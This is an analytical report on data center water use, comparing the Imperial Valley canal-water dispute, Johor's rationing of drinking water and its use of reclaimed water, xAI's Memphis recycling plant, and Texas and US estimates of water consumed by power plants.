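Section 1011 treats water saved by fallowing as conserved water and allows its transfer to a different use. The district uses this law to transfer about 600,000 acre-feet (196 billion gallons, or 740 billion liters) a year to San Diego, Los Angeles and other places outside the valley. The company argues that because the district sends conserved water to distant cities, it can't refuse the same arrangement to a landowner next to its own canal.

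The law may not support this, though it sounds fair. Section 1011 protects the holder of the water right, which in the Imperial Valley is the district. The district's choice to sell conserved water does not obviously entitle each landowner to redirect some of it.

The other law, section 22251, looks more promising for the company. It lets a landowner assign allotted water to someone else "for use within the district", with no stated limit on the purpose. However, it refers to water allotted under the section before it, which concerns water that districts distribute for irrigation. The company says no court has limited the section to farming, but it supports its own reading with a 1957 dissent and an 1896 US Supreme Court case about an older version of the law.

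### The district's reasons

The district objected to the data center's location, according to the company's quotations from the refusal letter. It did not tell the company that it was short of water. The site is in the area where the city of Imperial expects to grow, and it borders land that the city supplies with treated water. The district cited Regulation 21, which bars new canal connections within 300 feet (91 meters) of a drinking-water source with enough capacity. It added that the city could apply for more river water if it needed more to serve the data center. The district was therefore open to considering the same use of river water if the city supplied it, but the city was suing to block the project.

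The district's lawyer declined to discuss the case with KPBS, so the best guide to how the district might reply is its own rules, which the company attached to the petition.

The company has a good argument on Regulation 21. The rule is titled "Small Parcel Service", and the district lists "General Industrial Service" as a separate type. The rule normally limits connections to six inches (15 cm) across, and much of it is about households that rely on untreated canal water. But it also covers irrigation and other non-domestic uses, so the company's point that it wants raw water rather than drinking water isn't decisive.

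The company also found industrial-zoned parcels inside the city that receive canal water despite nearby water mains. These examples are weaker because the rule restricts only new connections. One of the parcels gets about 6 acre-feet per acre, slightly more than the company's farm, so it is probably a field the district has irrigated for years.

Other rules favor the district. The company claims that filing the standard ownership form automatically entitled it to service, but under Regulation 3 the form "does not in itself bind IID to serve". Regulation 2 subjects new industrial projects to the separate supply policy, which requires the board to approve an agreement. If the company defeats Regulation 21, the court might well send the application back to the district for a new decision instead of ordering it to deliver water.

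The board would probably be unsympathetic. Its chair, Karin Eugenio, published an article opposing the project in December 2025. According to the petition, she told a candidates' forum on May 9 that the district would require an environmental study before supplying water, and that she assumed the developer would have to find his own water. She reportedly also said that nobody had asked the district for water yet, although the district had turned the company down eight days earlier. The staff may have handled the application without her. The company cites such statements as evidence of bias, an argument that could help it if the board refuses again.

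### Would idling the farm offset the data center?

Rucci has described the plan as having "zero impact" on the river. The normal check is to compare how much water the farm and the data center consume, because runoff from fields usually returns to a river. In the Imperial Valley, runoff drains into the Salton Sea, which has no outlet. None of it returns to the Colorado, so all the water the district delivers counts as consumption of river water.

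The water delivered to the farm is therefore the right measure of the effect on the river. The company's figure of 803.7 acre-feet is the farm's average allotment over ten years. If the farm used less than its allotment, fallowing it would save less than that figure.

Even the farm's full allotment would not cover the data center's demand. The average allotment is 76 acre-feet (25 million gallons, or 94 million liters) a year short. The 2025 allotment of 733.6 acre-feet is 146 acre-feet (48 million gallons, or 181 million liters) short, a sixth of the demand. The company would fill the gap from two parcels on the building site. One has a small pipe, for which the district charges $125 per half-year. The other could get about 128 acre-feet (42 million gallons, or 158 million liters) a year, by the company's estimate, but it has been out of service. Any water that parcel received would be new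 demand, and since the district's total is capped, other users in the valley would probably have to give up that water.

The Salton Sea is a separate problem because it depends on farm runoff. If a quarter of the farm's water runs off, idling the farm would reduce the flow into the sea by about 65 million gallons (248 million liters) a year. A cooling tower at four cycles of concentration would also drain a quarter of its water, about 72 million gallons (271 million liters) a year. That water could roughly replace the lost runoff in volume if it reached the sea, but it would be much saltier. If the company sent it to an evaporation pond instead, nothing would replace the runoff.

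The saving would at least be new if the farm would otherwise have stayed in production, and KPBS describes it as active farmland. But the district also runs programs that pay for conservation, and the company should not get credit for savings that the district already counts toward its transfers.

The saving might not last, because the company leases the farm and the right to water service belongs to the land. When the lease ends, the owner could ask for irrigation water again while the data center still needed cooling. A lasting offset would require a restriction that binds future owners for as long as the data center operates. It would also need a plan for drought, because a farmer can plant less in a dry year, but the data center would need another source of water or some dry cooling.

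### The environmental review

Even if the company won against the district in court, it would still need approvals unrelated to who owns the water before it could build.

The California Environmental Quality Act requires public agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it, if they have discretion over the approval. Imperial County exempted the data center from this review because it considered the project a use that its industrial zoning already allowed. County planners considered the merger of several parcels into one site the only step where the county had a choice, according to KPBS's *Imperial County supervisors clear path for massive data center complex* (2026). The supervisors approved the merger 4–1 in April 2026.

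The city of Imperial and the Sierra Club, an environmental group, challenged that approval. On September 9, Judge Brooks Anderholt overturned it and ordered a review of the whole project (Suzuki, 2026, *Court overturns approval of Imperial County data center, orders environmental review*). The judge did not rule out a data center on the site. Imperial Valley Computer Manufacturing notes in its *Real Parties in Interest's Objections to Tentative Decision* that his earlier draft accepted data centers as a permitted use in the county's industrial zones. But a full review must address water and can take a year or more.

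### A nearby ruling on 50 years of water

In August 2026, a California appeals court ruled in *Comite Civico del Valle v. County of Imperial* on a geothermal power and lithium project beside the Salton Sea. The project would withdraw about 6,500 acre-feet (2.1 billion gallons, or 8.0 billion liters) a year from the district's supply, more than seven times as much as the data center would.

The county's environmental report mostly assumed that the project would last 30 years, but in court the county and the developer described a 50-year project. The court found no substantial evidence that the district could supply the project with water for 50 years. According to CEQA Developments, a law firm's blog, the district had told the county that its water supply assessment couldn't extend beyond 30 years.

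The court also rejected the county's plans for coping with a cut in the district's share of the Colorado. Under those plans, the developer could pump groundwater, reuse farm drainage or reduce production, but the county had not shown that any of these options was feasible or made them binding. The county also had not studied the effect on air quality. As the Salton Sea shrinks, wind picks up dust containing farm chemicals from the exposed lakebed.

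The court found that the county had too little evidence for its conclusions, not that the valley has too little water for industry. A data center could avoid some of the same mistakes. It needs far less water, and it could plan for a life of 30 years or less and commit to switching to dry cooling if the river supply were cut.

The farm offset would be harder to defend. The court treated any transfer of river water from farms to industry as a likely cause of lower flows into the Salton Sea, so a county that relied on fallowing would also have to study the dust. Offsetting more of the project's river use by fallowing would require a closer review of the effects on the sea. These parts of the opinion are published precedent, so they will affect other reviews in California. They don't help opponents where a project is lawfully exempt from review, or in states without a similar law.

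### The county's freeze

The county's moratorium on data centers is another separate dispute. In June 2026 the supervisors voted unanimously for a 45-day freeze, and in July they extended it until June 2027. The county would still process applications but could not approve them, according to inewsource (2026), a local news site.

That version lasted about two months. In Imperial County Superior Court's *Tentative Decision* (2026), issued on August 21, Judge Jeffrey Jones directed the county to set aside both ordinances. State law allows an emergency freeze only if new approvals would cause a "current and immediate threat" to public health, safety or welfare. The county had cited residents' concerns and possible conflicts with future zoning rules, but had not identified the harm. Jones gave the county a fairly clear way to try again by noting that he would not have weighed whether its facts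 were true if they had described such a threat.

The supervisors voted on October 6 to reinstate a temporary freeze. Two of them also want a special election on data centers (Suzuki, 2026, *Two Imperial County supervisors press for special election on data centers*). The water suit was still open in mid-October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Imperial County Judge Halts Proposed AI Data Center, Orders Full Environmental Review* (2026).

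The company could try to make the water suit unnecessary by redesigning the data center with dry cooling, as Beale did in Tucson. But Beale got its electricity from a separate utility, while the Imperial Valley's district controls both water and power, so the company would need electricity from the board it is suing for water. State senator Steve Padilla has said the data center could use almost twice as much electricity as the whole county did in 2024, and the district said in December 2025 that it had made no commitment to supply the data center. Dry cooling would require even more power for each unit of computing.

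## Johor, Malaysia: rationing water to data centers

Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, rations water to data centers rather than refusing it outright, as Tucson did. It gives its operating data centers 29% of the drinking water they requested and tells those that need more to use treated wastewater.

### Why data centers gathered there

Singapore banned new large data centers from 2019 to 2022, and since then has approved only those that meet its sustainability requirements. Developers who wanted to be near Singapore's undersea cables and engineers built across the strait in Johor instead. *Annual Consultation Report Malaysia 2026*, by the regional economic research office AMRO, lists other attractions, including cheap electricity, abundant rain and Malaysia's neutrality between the United States and China. Johor had almost no data center capacity in 2020, but by 2024 it had 397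 MW at 12 sites, nearly 80% of Malaysia's total.

The state welcomed the industry, but in April 2024 it set up a committee of 20 agencies to review each project's water and electricity needs before the developer could seek planning permission. AMRO reports that about 30% of the applications submitted between June and October that year failed, mostly because the operators had not shown that they would use resources sustainably.

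### The restrictions of November 2025

Johor's main difficulty is moving water from the center and east, where most of its supplies are, to the south, near Singapore, where demand is highest. In early November 2025 a sand-mining accident forced four treatment plants to close and left many residents without water. The accident added to public anger about data centers' water use, although data centers had not caused it.

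Later that month the state asked operators to wait at least 18 months before any expansion that relied on water cooling. Lee Ting Han, the state's investment chief, told investors that water for cooling would not be available before 2027, according to AsiaNews' *Johor State halts development of water-based data centres until 2027*. Projects to carry more water south were due to finish in mid-2027.

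The request was narrower than many headlines suggested. It covered only data centers that use the public water supply for evaporative cooling around the clock, according to w.media's *Stressing over Johor’s ‘water stress’* (2025), a trade-press opinion article. Operators could still expand with dry cooling or another source of water. But James Rix of the property firm JLL estimated in the same article that about 60% of Malaysia's data centers used evaporative cooling, so the request could have affected much of the industry.

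On November 26 the state announced that it would also stop approving "Tier 1 and Tier 2" data centers. By then it had approved 51 projects, of which 17 were operating, 11 were under construction and 23 had won approval that year, according to The Star's *Malaysia’s data centre hub tightens approvals on water worries*.

Other Malaysian states face the same problem. Data center projects in Johor, Selangor and Negeri Sembilan have requested about 213 MGD (808 million liters per day), according to national water regulator figures cited by the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia. Only about 38 MGD (142 million liters per day) is realistic. In October 2026 the federal trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, complained that state governments, in their excitement, "don't calculate how much water is actually available" (Alhadjri, 2026, *Johari warns states against overcommitting water for data centres*).

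### What the 1.05% figure measures

On November 20, 2026, Mohamad Fazli Mohamad Salleh, who is responsible for public works in the state government, gave the state assembly the figures below. They come from EconoTimes' *Johor Says Data Centers Use 1.05% of Treated Water Output* (2026), except for the percentages in the last column, most of which are calculated from the volumes.

| Treated water in Johor | Volume per day | Share of output |
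|---|---|---|
| Average output | 537 million gallons (2,034 million liters) | 100% |
| Household use | 239 million gallons (904 million liters) | 44% |
| Industrial use | 168 million gallons (635 million liters) | 31% |
| Requested for the 19 operating data centers | 19.3 million gallons (73.088 million liters) | 3.6% |
| Approved for those data centers | 5.6 million gallons (21.277 million liters) | 1.05% |

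The approved share is 29% (21.277 / 73.088). Households and industry together account for three quarters of the output. The remaining 131 million gallons (495 million liters) a day is 23 times what the data centers may take, and most of it is presumably lost to leaks or never billed.

The 1.05% is the volume of water approved for data centers divided by Johor's treated water output. Berita Harian's *Johor hadkan bekalan air pusat data pada 1.05 peratus* (2026), in Malay, correctly calls it approved supply, but EconoTimes and The Star's *Data centres use just over 1% of Johor's treated water output* (2026) describe it as water the data centers use. Actual use might be much lower, particularly at sites that are still filling up with servers.

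The figure also leaves out data centers still being built, which will matter more for future demand. w.media reports that Johor could have more than 5 GW of capacity by 2030. AMRO estimates that each 100 MW needs 1.1 MGD (4.2 million liters per day), close to the 1.25 MGD (4.7 million liters per day) in the earlier example. At AMRO's rate, 5 GW with evaporative cooling would need 55 MGD (210 million liters per day), about a tenth of what Johor now produces. This may help explain why the state would ration an industry that takes only 1% of its water.

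Water can also run short locally even when the statewide percentage is low. All 19 data centers get their drinking water from two treatment plants, Semangar and Sungai Johor, so their share of those plants' output must be higher than 1.05%. It is also unclear whether the approved volume is a daily average or a maximum. This matters less in Johor than in Indiana, because Johor is near the equator and hot all year, so a cooling tower's water use varies less.

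The 71% cut probably did less harm than it seems. At the two rates above, the requested water could have cooled 1.5 to 1.7 GW by evaporation, and the approved water is enough for about 450 to 510 MW. Malaysia had only 0.86 to 1 GW of data center capacity in total at the end of 2025, so the operators must have been requesting water for later phases as well, or more than they needed.

### The drought of late 2026

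By mid-November 2026, six of Johor's dams had fallen to critical levels, according to Berita Harian's *Empangan Johor kritikal, 13 loji rawatan air berisiko* (2026). Forecasters expected a very strong El Niño, the Pacific warming that often brings drought to Southeast Asia. Fazli told the assembly that the risk would be highest from late January to mid-March 2027, and that 13 treatment plants could run short of raw water.

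He rejected claims that data centers were draining the six dams. He said two of them serve no operating data center, two mainly supply the Pontian district, and two supply homes and industry in and around Pasir Gudang. The data centers' two treatment plants take their water from the Johor River. If he is right, the data centers did not cause the dams' water levels to fall. But the data centers are still vulnerable to drought, because rivers also shrink in dry weather and Johor must supply water to Singapore as well.

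The state plans to seed clouds and move up to 79 MGD (300 million liters per day) of raw water between sources, and it may also pump water from old mining pools and quarries, according to AsiaOne's *As Super El Nino looms, Johor rolls out plan* (2026). It would supply areas in turn only as a last resort. Households, hospitals and dialysis centers would get priority for emergency water. Fazli did not announce a plan to cut off data centers first, but operators that want more cooling water must get it from Johor Special Water, the state-linked company that handles reclaimed water.

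### Do lower-tier data centers use 200 times more water?

Mohd Jafni Md Shukor, the state's housing and local government chief, justified the ban on Tier 1 and Tier 2 data centers by saying that they could use up to 50 million liters (13 million gallons) of water a day, as much as 200 times more than higher-tier ones. w.media's *Johor stops approving Tier 1 and Tier 2 data centers* (2025) gives typical use in the higher tiers as 200,000 liters (53,000 gallons) a day, which would make the ratio 250. The 200 may come from 40 million liters, the low end of a range that officials also gave.

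The usual industry tiers grade reliability. A Tier 1 data center has a single path for power and cooling, and Tier 2 adds some spare equipment. Engineers can maintain any part of a Tier 3 data center without shutting it down, and a Tier 4 data center can survive a major equipment failure. The tier doesn't determine how heat leaves the building, so a data center of any tier can use cooling towers or dry cooling.

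The volumes are also too large for ordinary low-tier data centers, which tend to be small. At AMRO's rate, a data center would need a capacity of about 1.2 GW to use 50 million liters a day, which is more than the capacity of all of Malaysia's data centers at the end of 2025. Johor's 19 operating data centers together have approval for less than 25 million liters a day. Their original requests averaged only 3.8 million liters (1.0 million gallons) a day each.

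The state seems to have used "tier" to mean a type of cooling. In August 2025 Johor's chief minister, Onn Hafiz Ghazi, announced that the state was the first in Malaysia to adopt "Tier 4 data centre technology", which The Sun's *Johor leads Malaysia with Tier 4 data centre tech and water sustainability* describes as advanced air cooling and wastewater recycling. If that is what officials meant in November, they were banning heavy users of drinking water, and the comparison is between a giant evaporatively cooled campus and one that barely uses water for cooling. The first could use 200 times as much water as the second, but because of its cooling rather than its reliability.

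If the committee applies the rule's wording literally, a Tier 3 data center with cooling towers could meet it without saving any water, while a dry-cooled Tier 2 project would fail. In practice the committee also reviews each project's water demand, which should catch the Tier 3 project.

### How reclaimed water reaches a cooling tower

Johor has far more wastewater than its data centers could use. Its sewage plants produce 282 million gallons (1,067 million liters) of treated effluent per day, according to The Sun. That is 50 times the amount of drinking water approved for the data centers. Bridge Data Centres, which runs large data centers in the region, uses some of the effluent at its campus in Ulu Tiram.

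1. **Source.** Indah Water Konsortium, the national sewerage company, treats household sewage as usual. Johor Special Water has exclusive rights to wastewater reclamation projects, under a 2011 agreement described in Batam News Asia's *Johor leads Malaysia in using reclaimed water for data centre cooling* (2025), and arranges delivery. The initial supply to Bridge is 1.1 MGD (4 million liters per day).
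2. **Pipeline.** The effluent travels through 6.5 km (4 miles) of underground pipe, according to Bernama's *IWK Supplies 12 MLD Reclaimed Water To Johor Data Centres* (2025).
3. **Treatment.** Bridge Data Centres uses a membrane bioreactor, in which bacteria break down remaining organic matter and a fine membrane filters out the solids. Pumps then force the water through reverse osmosis membranes, which hold back most of the dissolved salts. The plant recovers up to 85% of the water, according to the technology writer Mah. The rest carries away the salts.
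4. **Cooling.** The clean water replaces what the cooling equipment evaporates and drains.

Treated sewage is normally saltier than the tap water it came from, because people add salts and detergents. It can also contain phosphates, which form scale, and ammonia, which corrodes some metals. If it has twice the dissolved minerals of tap water and the operator uses it without reverse osmosis, a tower that could run at four cycles of concentration on tap water can run at only two before reaching the same salinity. For 100 MW of heat, the tower's withdrawal rises from 1.25 MGD to 1.88 MGD (7.1 million liters per day), and it discharges half of that.

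Reverse osmosis avoids this. With few minerals in the supply, the tower might run at nine cycles and need only 1.06 MGD (4.0 million liters per day). At 85% recovery, the treatment plant would take in 1.25 MGD of effluent to produce that, the same volume the tower would use if it ran on tap water at four cycles. The extra treatment typically uses very roughly 1 kilowatt-hour per cubic meter (264 gallons) of water, or less than 0.2 MW for this site. Avoiding evaporation at Google's Nevada data center appeared to take 7 to 11 MW for each 100 MW of computing, so if a sewage plant is nearby, using reclaimed water saves drinking water with much less electricity.

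Construction can also be quick. Bridge finished its plant in ten months, and the plant began producing water in June 2025. w.media reports a capacity of 5 million liters (1.3 million gallons) a day, with plans to expand to 20 million (5.3 million gallons). It describes the cost only as "multimillion-dollar".

New drinking-water plants in Johor are cheap by American standards but slower to build. Free Malaysia Today's *Johor to build 4 water treatment plants to meet data centre demands* (2024) gives costs for three of them, equal to about $1 million to $4 million per MGD at the exchange rate at the time. A year later, two of the three were still in design. An expansion at Semangar should add 13 MGD (50 million liters per day) in 2027, according to Berita Harian's *Loji Air Semangar Johor tambah 50j liter air sehari* (2026).

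Reclaimed water is still a small part of the supply. In August 2025, Indah Water could provide up to 3.2 MGD (12 million liters per day) to two data center companies, Bridge and Computility. By then, data centers had asked Johor Special Water for 36 MGD (136 million liters per day). The effluent exists, but each site needs its own pipes and treatment, and whoever controls the sewage must agree to sell it, as the failed deal in the Imperial Valley showed. Johor is also studying whether data centers could use treated water from polluted rivers, according to *Johor kaji pusat data guna air terawat daripada sungai tercemar* (Khairul Mohd Ali, 2026).

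### xAI's unfinished plant in Memphis

Elon Musk's AI company xAI promised Memphis, Tennessee, a much larger water recycling plant when it built its Colossus 1 data center there. The plant would treat up to 13 million gallons (49 million liters) of municipal wastewater per day for xAI and other industrial users, and reduce pumping from the aquifer that supplies the city's drinking water. xAI would buy drinking water from the local utility until the plant was ready, which was supposed to be in fall 2026.

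xAI broke ground on the water reuse plant in October 2025 and stopped work the following April. Musk said that xAI had to finish its second Memphis data center first. The head of the utility suggested that cost was another reason. He had told xAI that the plant would probably cost $200 million, while the company hoped to build it for $80 million. *XAI sidelines major water reuse project as IPO looms* (Wittenberg and Willson, 2026) reported that the city could not force xAI to continue. The land deal allowed the city to buy back the site only if construction had not begun.

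By June xAI had agreed to restart the project by the first quarter of 2027, but the original engineers had left and it needed a new design team (Wastewater Digest's *xAI commits to restarting Memphis wastewater recycling project in 2027*). On November 20, 2026, city officials confirmed that construction would resume in January (The Daily Memphian's *After delays, officials confirm construction of SpaceXSI’s wastewater-treatment plant will resume*).

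Colossus 1 kept running despite this, with 340 MW of computing power in June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer*. xAI has asked the utility for up to 3.7 million gallons (14 million liters) of drinking water per day for its first two Memphis sites, and the second site will not use water from the recycling plant even after the plant opens.

At $200 million, xAI's recycling plant would cost about $15 million per million gallons of daily capacity, toward the low end of the $10 million to $40 million that Han and colleagues give for new water capacity in the United States. Still, xAI had little reason to pay for it while it could buy drinking water. Operators in Johor have a stronger reason to finish their plants because their drinking water is capped. A city that wants a recycling plant could create a similar incentive by ending the interim supply of drinking water on a fixed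 date.

### What happened to Johor's computing capacity

Operators in Johor mostly looked for other sources of water. Besides Bridge and Computility, w.media names DayOne and AirTrunk among the companies working on their own solutions. Some operators bought water and brought it in by tanker, which is expensive and hard to sustain for a large campus. Even before the November 2025 request, Sedenak Tech Park was telling prospective tenants in its second phase that they would have to wait until the last quarter of 2026 for water and power connections.

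No operator appears to have canceled a project because of the restrictions, though companies rarely announce such decisions. In early 2026 a member of parliament asked how much foreign investment in Malaysia had been postponed or might be lost because of Johor's deferral. The trade ministry replied that no investment had been postponed due to water, according to EdgeProp's *No postponement of data centre investments due to water supply constraints*. The ministry's job is to attract investment, so its answer is weak evidence by itself.

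Switching to dry cooling should be fairly easy for new AI halls. Johor's afternoons are usually 31 to 33°C, and by the earlier estimate, dry coolers can serve liquid-cooled racks without chillers until the air reaches about 36°C. Switching would be harder for conventional air-cooled servers, which would need chillers nearly every day of the year. But Johor may have enough power to run them. AsiaOne reports an average peak load of 3,349 megavolt-amperes (roughly the same number of megawatts) against an installed capacity of 9,405. It is less clear how many operators have switched.

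Johor's data center capacity grew from 397 MW in 2024 to about 700 to 800 MW by the end of 2025, if it kept its 80% share of the Malaysian total. The approved drinking water and the 12 million liters (3.2 million gallons) a day of reclaimed water could together cool about that much capacity by evaporation. The close match is partly coincidence, but it suggests that rationing did not leave the existing data centers short of water.

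The evidence for 2026 is thinner. Johor had 10 operating data centers in September 2024, 17 in November 2025 and 19 in November 2026, so openings slowed sharply after the restrictions. Water may be part of the reason, but delays in power connections may be too. The number of openings also doesn't show how much capacity was added, since one large campus can add more megawatts than several small ones. After the restrictions began, AMRO still expected Malaysia to reach 3 to 4 GW of data center capacity by 2029, with Johor as one of its two main hubs.

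## Texas and Taiwan: water for electricity and chips

Johor rations only the water that data centers use on site. Power plants also use water to generate electricity for data centers, and factories use it to make their chips. The Pacific Institute (2026), a water research group, reports that this indirect use is typically much larger than on-site use, though companies often leave it out of their reports. This section examines power plants in Texas because several groups have estimated the water they use for data centers and got very different answers. It examines chip factories in Taiwan because TSMC makes most of the world's AI processors there and a severe drought tested the industry in 2021.

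### How power plants use water

Coal, nuclear and many gas plants use steam to turn a turbine. The steam has to condense back into water before it returns to the boiler, and a separate supply of cooling water usually removes its heat. Plants commonly cool the steam in one of three ways.

- Once-through cooling takes water from a river, lake or sea, runs it through the plant once and returns it warmer. Masanet cites withdrawals of more than 200 liters (53 gallons) per kilowatt-hour.
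- Recirculating cooling sends the warm water to a tower or pond and then uses it again. It withdraws far less water but consumes most of it. At Texas gas plants with cooling towers, the consumptive ratio is about 75%, according to COMPASS, a research consortium at the University of Texas at Austin.
- Dry cooling uses air instead. It cuts water consumption by more than 90%, but the fans take 1 to 1.5% of the plant's output, compared with 0.5% for a wet tower, as Gaster (2026), in *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble*, explains. The plant also generates less electricity on hot days.

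Once-through plants consume only slightly less water than recirculating ones, even though they consume a tiny share of what they withdraw. The warmed water evaporates faster after it goes back to the river. Federal figures that Gaster cites work out at about 1.7 liters consumed per kilowatt-hour for once-through plants and 1.9 for recirculating ones.

How much water the plant evaporates depends mostly on how much heat it wastes. A nuclear plant turns about a third of its heat into electricity, so every kilowatt-hour it generates leaves two kilowatt-hours of heat to remove. At the earlier 100 MW example's rate of 1.48 liters per kilowatt-hour of heat, removing it would evaporate 3.0 liters of water.

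Gas plants can use much less water. A simple-cycle plant burns gas in a turbine and lets the hot exhaust go up the stack, so it makes no steam and needs very little water. A combined-cycle plant uses that exhaust to make steam for a second turbine. Only the steam part needs cooling, so the plant has to remove roughly half a kilowatt-hour of heat for each kilowatt-hour it generates, which evaporates about 0.7 liters of water.

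The Texas averages in the table come from *Watts Wasting Texas Water* (Mader, 2026), a Sierra Club report based on federal data for 2024.

| Type of generation | Water consumed (L/kWh) |
|---|---|
| Nuclear, Texas average | 2.5 |
| Coal, Texas average | 1.9 |
| Gas, Texas average | 0.9 |
| Steam plant with dry cooling | below 0.2 |
| Simple-cycle gas turbine | close to 0 |
| Solar panels | 0.02 or less |
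| Wind | close to 0 |

Water consumption varies a lot between individual plants. Among Texas coal plants, it ranged from 1.1 L/kWh at Sandy Creek to 4.2 L/kWh at J.K. Spruce in San Antonio.

### Why the Texas estimate fell by half

In July 2025 the Austin Chronicle reported an estimate by the Houston Advanced Research Center (HARC), a nonprofit, that Texas data centers would consume 49 billion gallons (185 billion liters) of water that year, on-site and off-site together. HARC estimated that the figure could reach 399 billion gallons (1.5 trillion liters) by 2030, or 6.6% of all water use in the state.

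The figures came from an unreleased paper. By September, HARC's estimate for 2025 was 25 billion gallons (95 billion liters), or 0.4% of state use, according to the Texas Tribune (2025). HARC published the paper in January 2026 and kept the lower number. Its press release, *Texas Data Center Boom Could Consume Up to 161 Billion Gallons* (2026), gives 29 to 161 billion gallons (110 to 609 billion liters) a year for 2030, up to 2.7% of state use.

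The press release doesn't explain the change, but HARC's other material has enough numbers to work out most of it. Cook's (2025) slides in *Thirsty Data* split the older total into 34 billion gallons (129 billion liters) for cooling and 15 billion (57 billion liters) at power plants. Mader puts consumption for cooling at 8 billion gallons (30 billion liters), apparently from HARC's final paper. That would leave 17 billion (64 billion liters) for power plants. So the estimate for cooling fell by about three quarters, while the estimate for power plants changed little.

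The slides also give the electricity demand of Texas data centers as 9,567 MW. At full power all year, they would use 84 billion kilowatt-hours, a figure we can use to work out what each estimate assumed about cooling.

| Consumption for cooling, 2025 | Implied WUE |
|---|---|
| Earlier estimate: 34 billion gallons (129 billion liters) | 1.5 L/kWh |
| Later estimate: 8 billion gallons (30 billion liters) | 0.36 L/kWh |

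A data center that removes all its heat by evaporation consumes about 1.5 L/kWh. The earlier estimate therefore treated almost every data center in Texas as if it ran cooling towers all year. The later one matches a national average of 95 gallons per megawatt-hour, which the slides quote from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. (Strictly, these rates use total electricity rather than computing electricity, so the WUE would be a little higher.)

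The lower figure is more realistic, though it may be slightly too low for cooling, since Han and colleagues found averages of 0.55 to 0.65 L/kWh among large US operators and Texas is hot. HARC's electricity figure, however, looks too high. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that all US data centers, excluding cryptocurrency mines, used 192 billion kilowatt-hours in 2024. Texas probably doesn't account for more than 40% of that. Data centers rarely run at full power all year, and the Texas total may include some cryptocurrency mining.

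The old projection for 2030 used a forecast from ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, of 77,965 MW of data center demand, 8.15 times the 2025 figure. Multiplying 49 billion gallons by 8.15 gave 399 billion. ERCOT later cut its forecast to 22,175 MW (Cook 2026, *Thirsty Data*), and HARC's new range covers both forecasts. At the 2025 rate of water use, the lower forecast would mean 58 billion gallons (219 billion liters) and the higher one 204 billion gallons (771 billion liters). HARC's range is lower at both ends, so HARC must also have assumed that data centers or power plants will use less water per kilowatt-hour.

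Old versions of these numbers still circulate. COMPASS's *Water Use Requirements for Data Centers in Texas*, an early version of its white paper, gives the old total as 50 billion gallons "solely for cooling", though almost a third was for power plants. It also misprints the newer estimate as 5 billion gallons. Axios' *Texas power plants use more water than data centers* (2026) credits the 25 billion gallons to UT Austin.

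COMPASS's own estimate is higher, at 43.5 billion gallons (165 billion liters) in 2025 and 224 billion (846 billion liters) in 2030. This may be partly because it uses a rate of 0.96 gallons (3.6 liters) of water consumed per kilowatt-hour of grid electricity, which is higher than federal data support. Texas thermal plants consumed 116 billion gallons (439 billion liters) in 2024, and the state generated roughly 500 to 600 billion kilowatt-hours, for an average of about 0.2 gallons (0.8 liters) per kilowatt-hour. HARC's 17 billion gallons for power plants implies nearly the same rate. COMPASS may have averaged across thermal plants without weighting them by output or counting wind and solar.

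Better data on cooling would resolve some of this uncertainty. In 2024 Texas's water board sent surveys to nearly 70 data centers. State law required them to answer, but only a third did. The maximum fine for not answering is $500.

### What on-site gas plants do to the total

Some developers are building their own gas plants because they can't get enough power from the grid quickly. COMPASS projects that gas will dominate this on-site generation in Texas. Whether these plants raise or lower water use depends on their type.

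If OpenAI's 1.2 GW campus in Abilene ran at full power and drew all its electricity from the Texas grid, power plants elsewhere would consume about 2.1 billion gallons (8 billion liters) of water a year to supply it. Simple-cycle turbines on the site would reduce that almost to zero, but they burn much more gas per kilowatt-hour than combined-cycle plants do.

A combined-cycle plant with cooling towers would consume about 2 billion gallons (7.8 billion liters) a year. The total would hardly change, but all the consumption would now be in Abilene. It would average 5.6 million gallons (21 million liters) a day, a quarter of the 22 million gallons (83 million liters) the city uses on an average day. With dry cooling, the same plant would need less than a tenth as much. A city that approves a data center with its own power plant should therefore ask how both will be cooled.

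How the data center itself is cooled matters even more. HARC's slides in *Thirsty Data*, including a later set by Gamarra, estimate that water-cooled chillers at Abilene would need 4.9 to 7.6 billion gallons (19 to 29 billion liters) a year, and a hybrid system 0.6 to 1.3 billion gallons (2.3 to 4.9 billion liters). The slides don't specify whether these figures are for withdrawal or consumption. Neither estimate applies if, as Crusoe says, the campus evaporates no water. The city's utility told the Texas Tribune that the cooling system would take 8 million gallons (30 million liters) to fill, with some additions later.

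Cook doubted such claims in an interview with the Austin Chronicle, arguing that water in a closed loop keeps getting warmer and can't provide the same cooling forever. But dry coolers remove that heat on each pass, though this uses some electricity.

Carbon capture could undo the water savings from on-site gas, because capture equipment needs cooling too. Spenrath and Datta (2025) estimate in *Powering Texas’ Digital Economy* that supplying data centers from gas plants with carbon capture would use 50 times as much water as supplying them from solar power.

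### The national estimate of 211 billion gallons

The *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, by Shehabi, Smith and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, gives the most widely cited national figures. It estimates that US data centers consumed 17.4 billion gallons (66 billion liters) of water on site in 2023, and that power plants consumed another 211 billion gallons (799 billion liters) to supply them with electricity. The second figure comes from the off-site formula given earlier.

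By Gaster's conversion, the estimate implies that an average kilowatt-hour took about 4.4 liters of water, more than any type of plant in the table above consumes. The figure is higher because of hydropower, which the table leaves out.

Reservoirs lose water to evaporation, and analysts disagree about how much of that loss to attribute to electricity. In one US data set that Masanet cites, hydropower consumes 84 L/kWh if analysts attribute all the evaporation to it. The figure for the same reservoirs is 4.3 L/kWh if they subtract what the land would have lost without the dam and divide the rest among all the reservoir's uses, including irrigation and flood control.

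Gaster prefers to exclude hydropower, leaving a rate of about 1.8 liters of water per kWh for thermal plants. If that rate applied to all the electricity in the national estimate, indirect consumption would fall to about 87 billion gallons (330 billion liters). That is still five times on-site consumption, down from twelve.

An average may also be the wrong measure for a new data center. Reservoirs lose as much water to evaporation whether or not a data center connects to the grid, and existing dams and nuclear plants usually can't generate much more electricity to supply it. The extra electricity comes from plants that can increase their output and, later, from new ones. This matters most in the Pacific Northwest, where dams raise Gaster's average to 2.1 gallons (7.9 liters) of water per kilowatt-hour. A new gas plant or solar farm would consume a small fraction of that.

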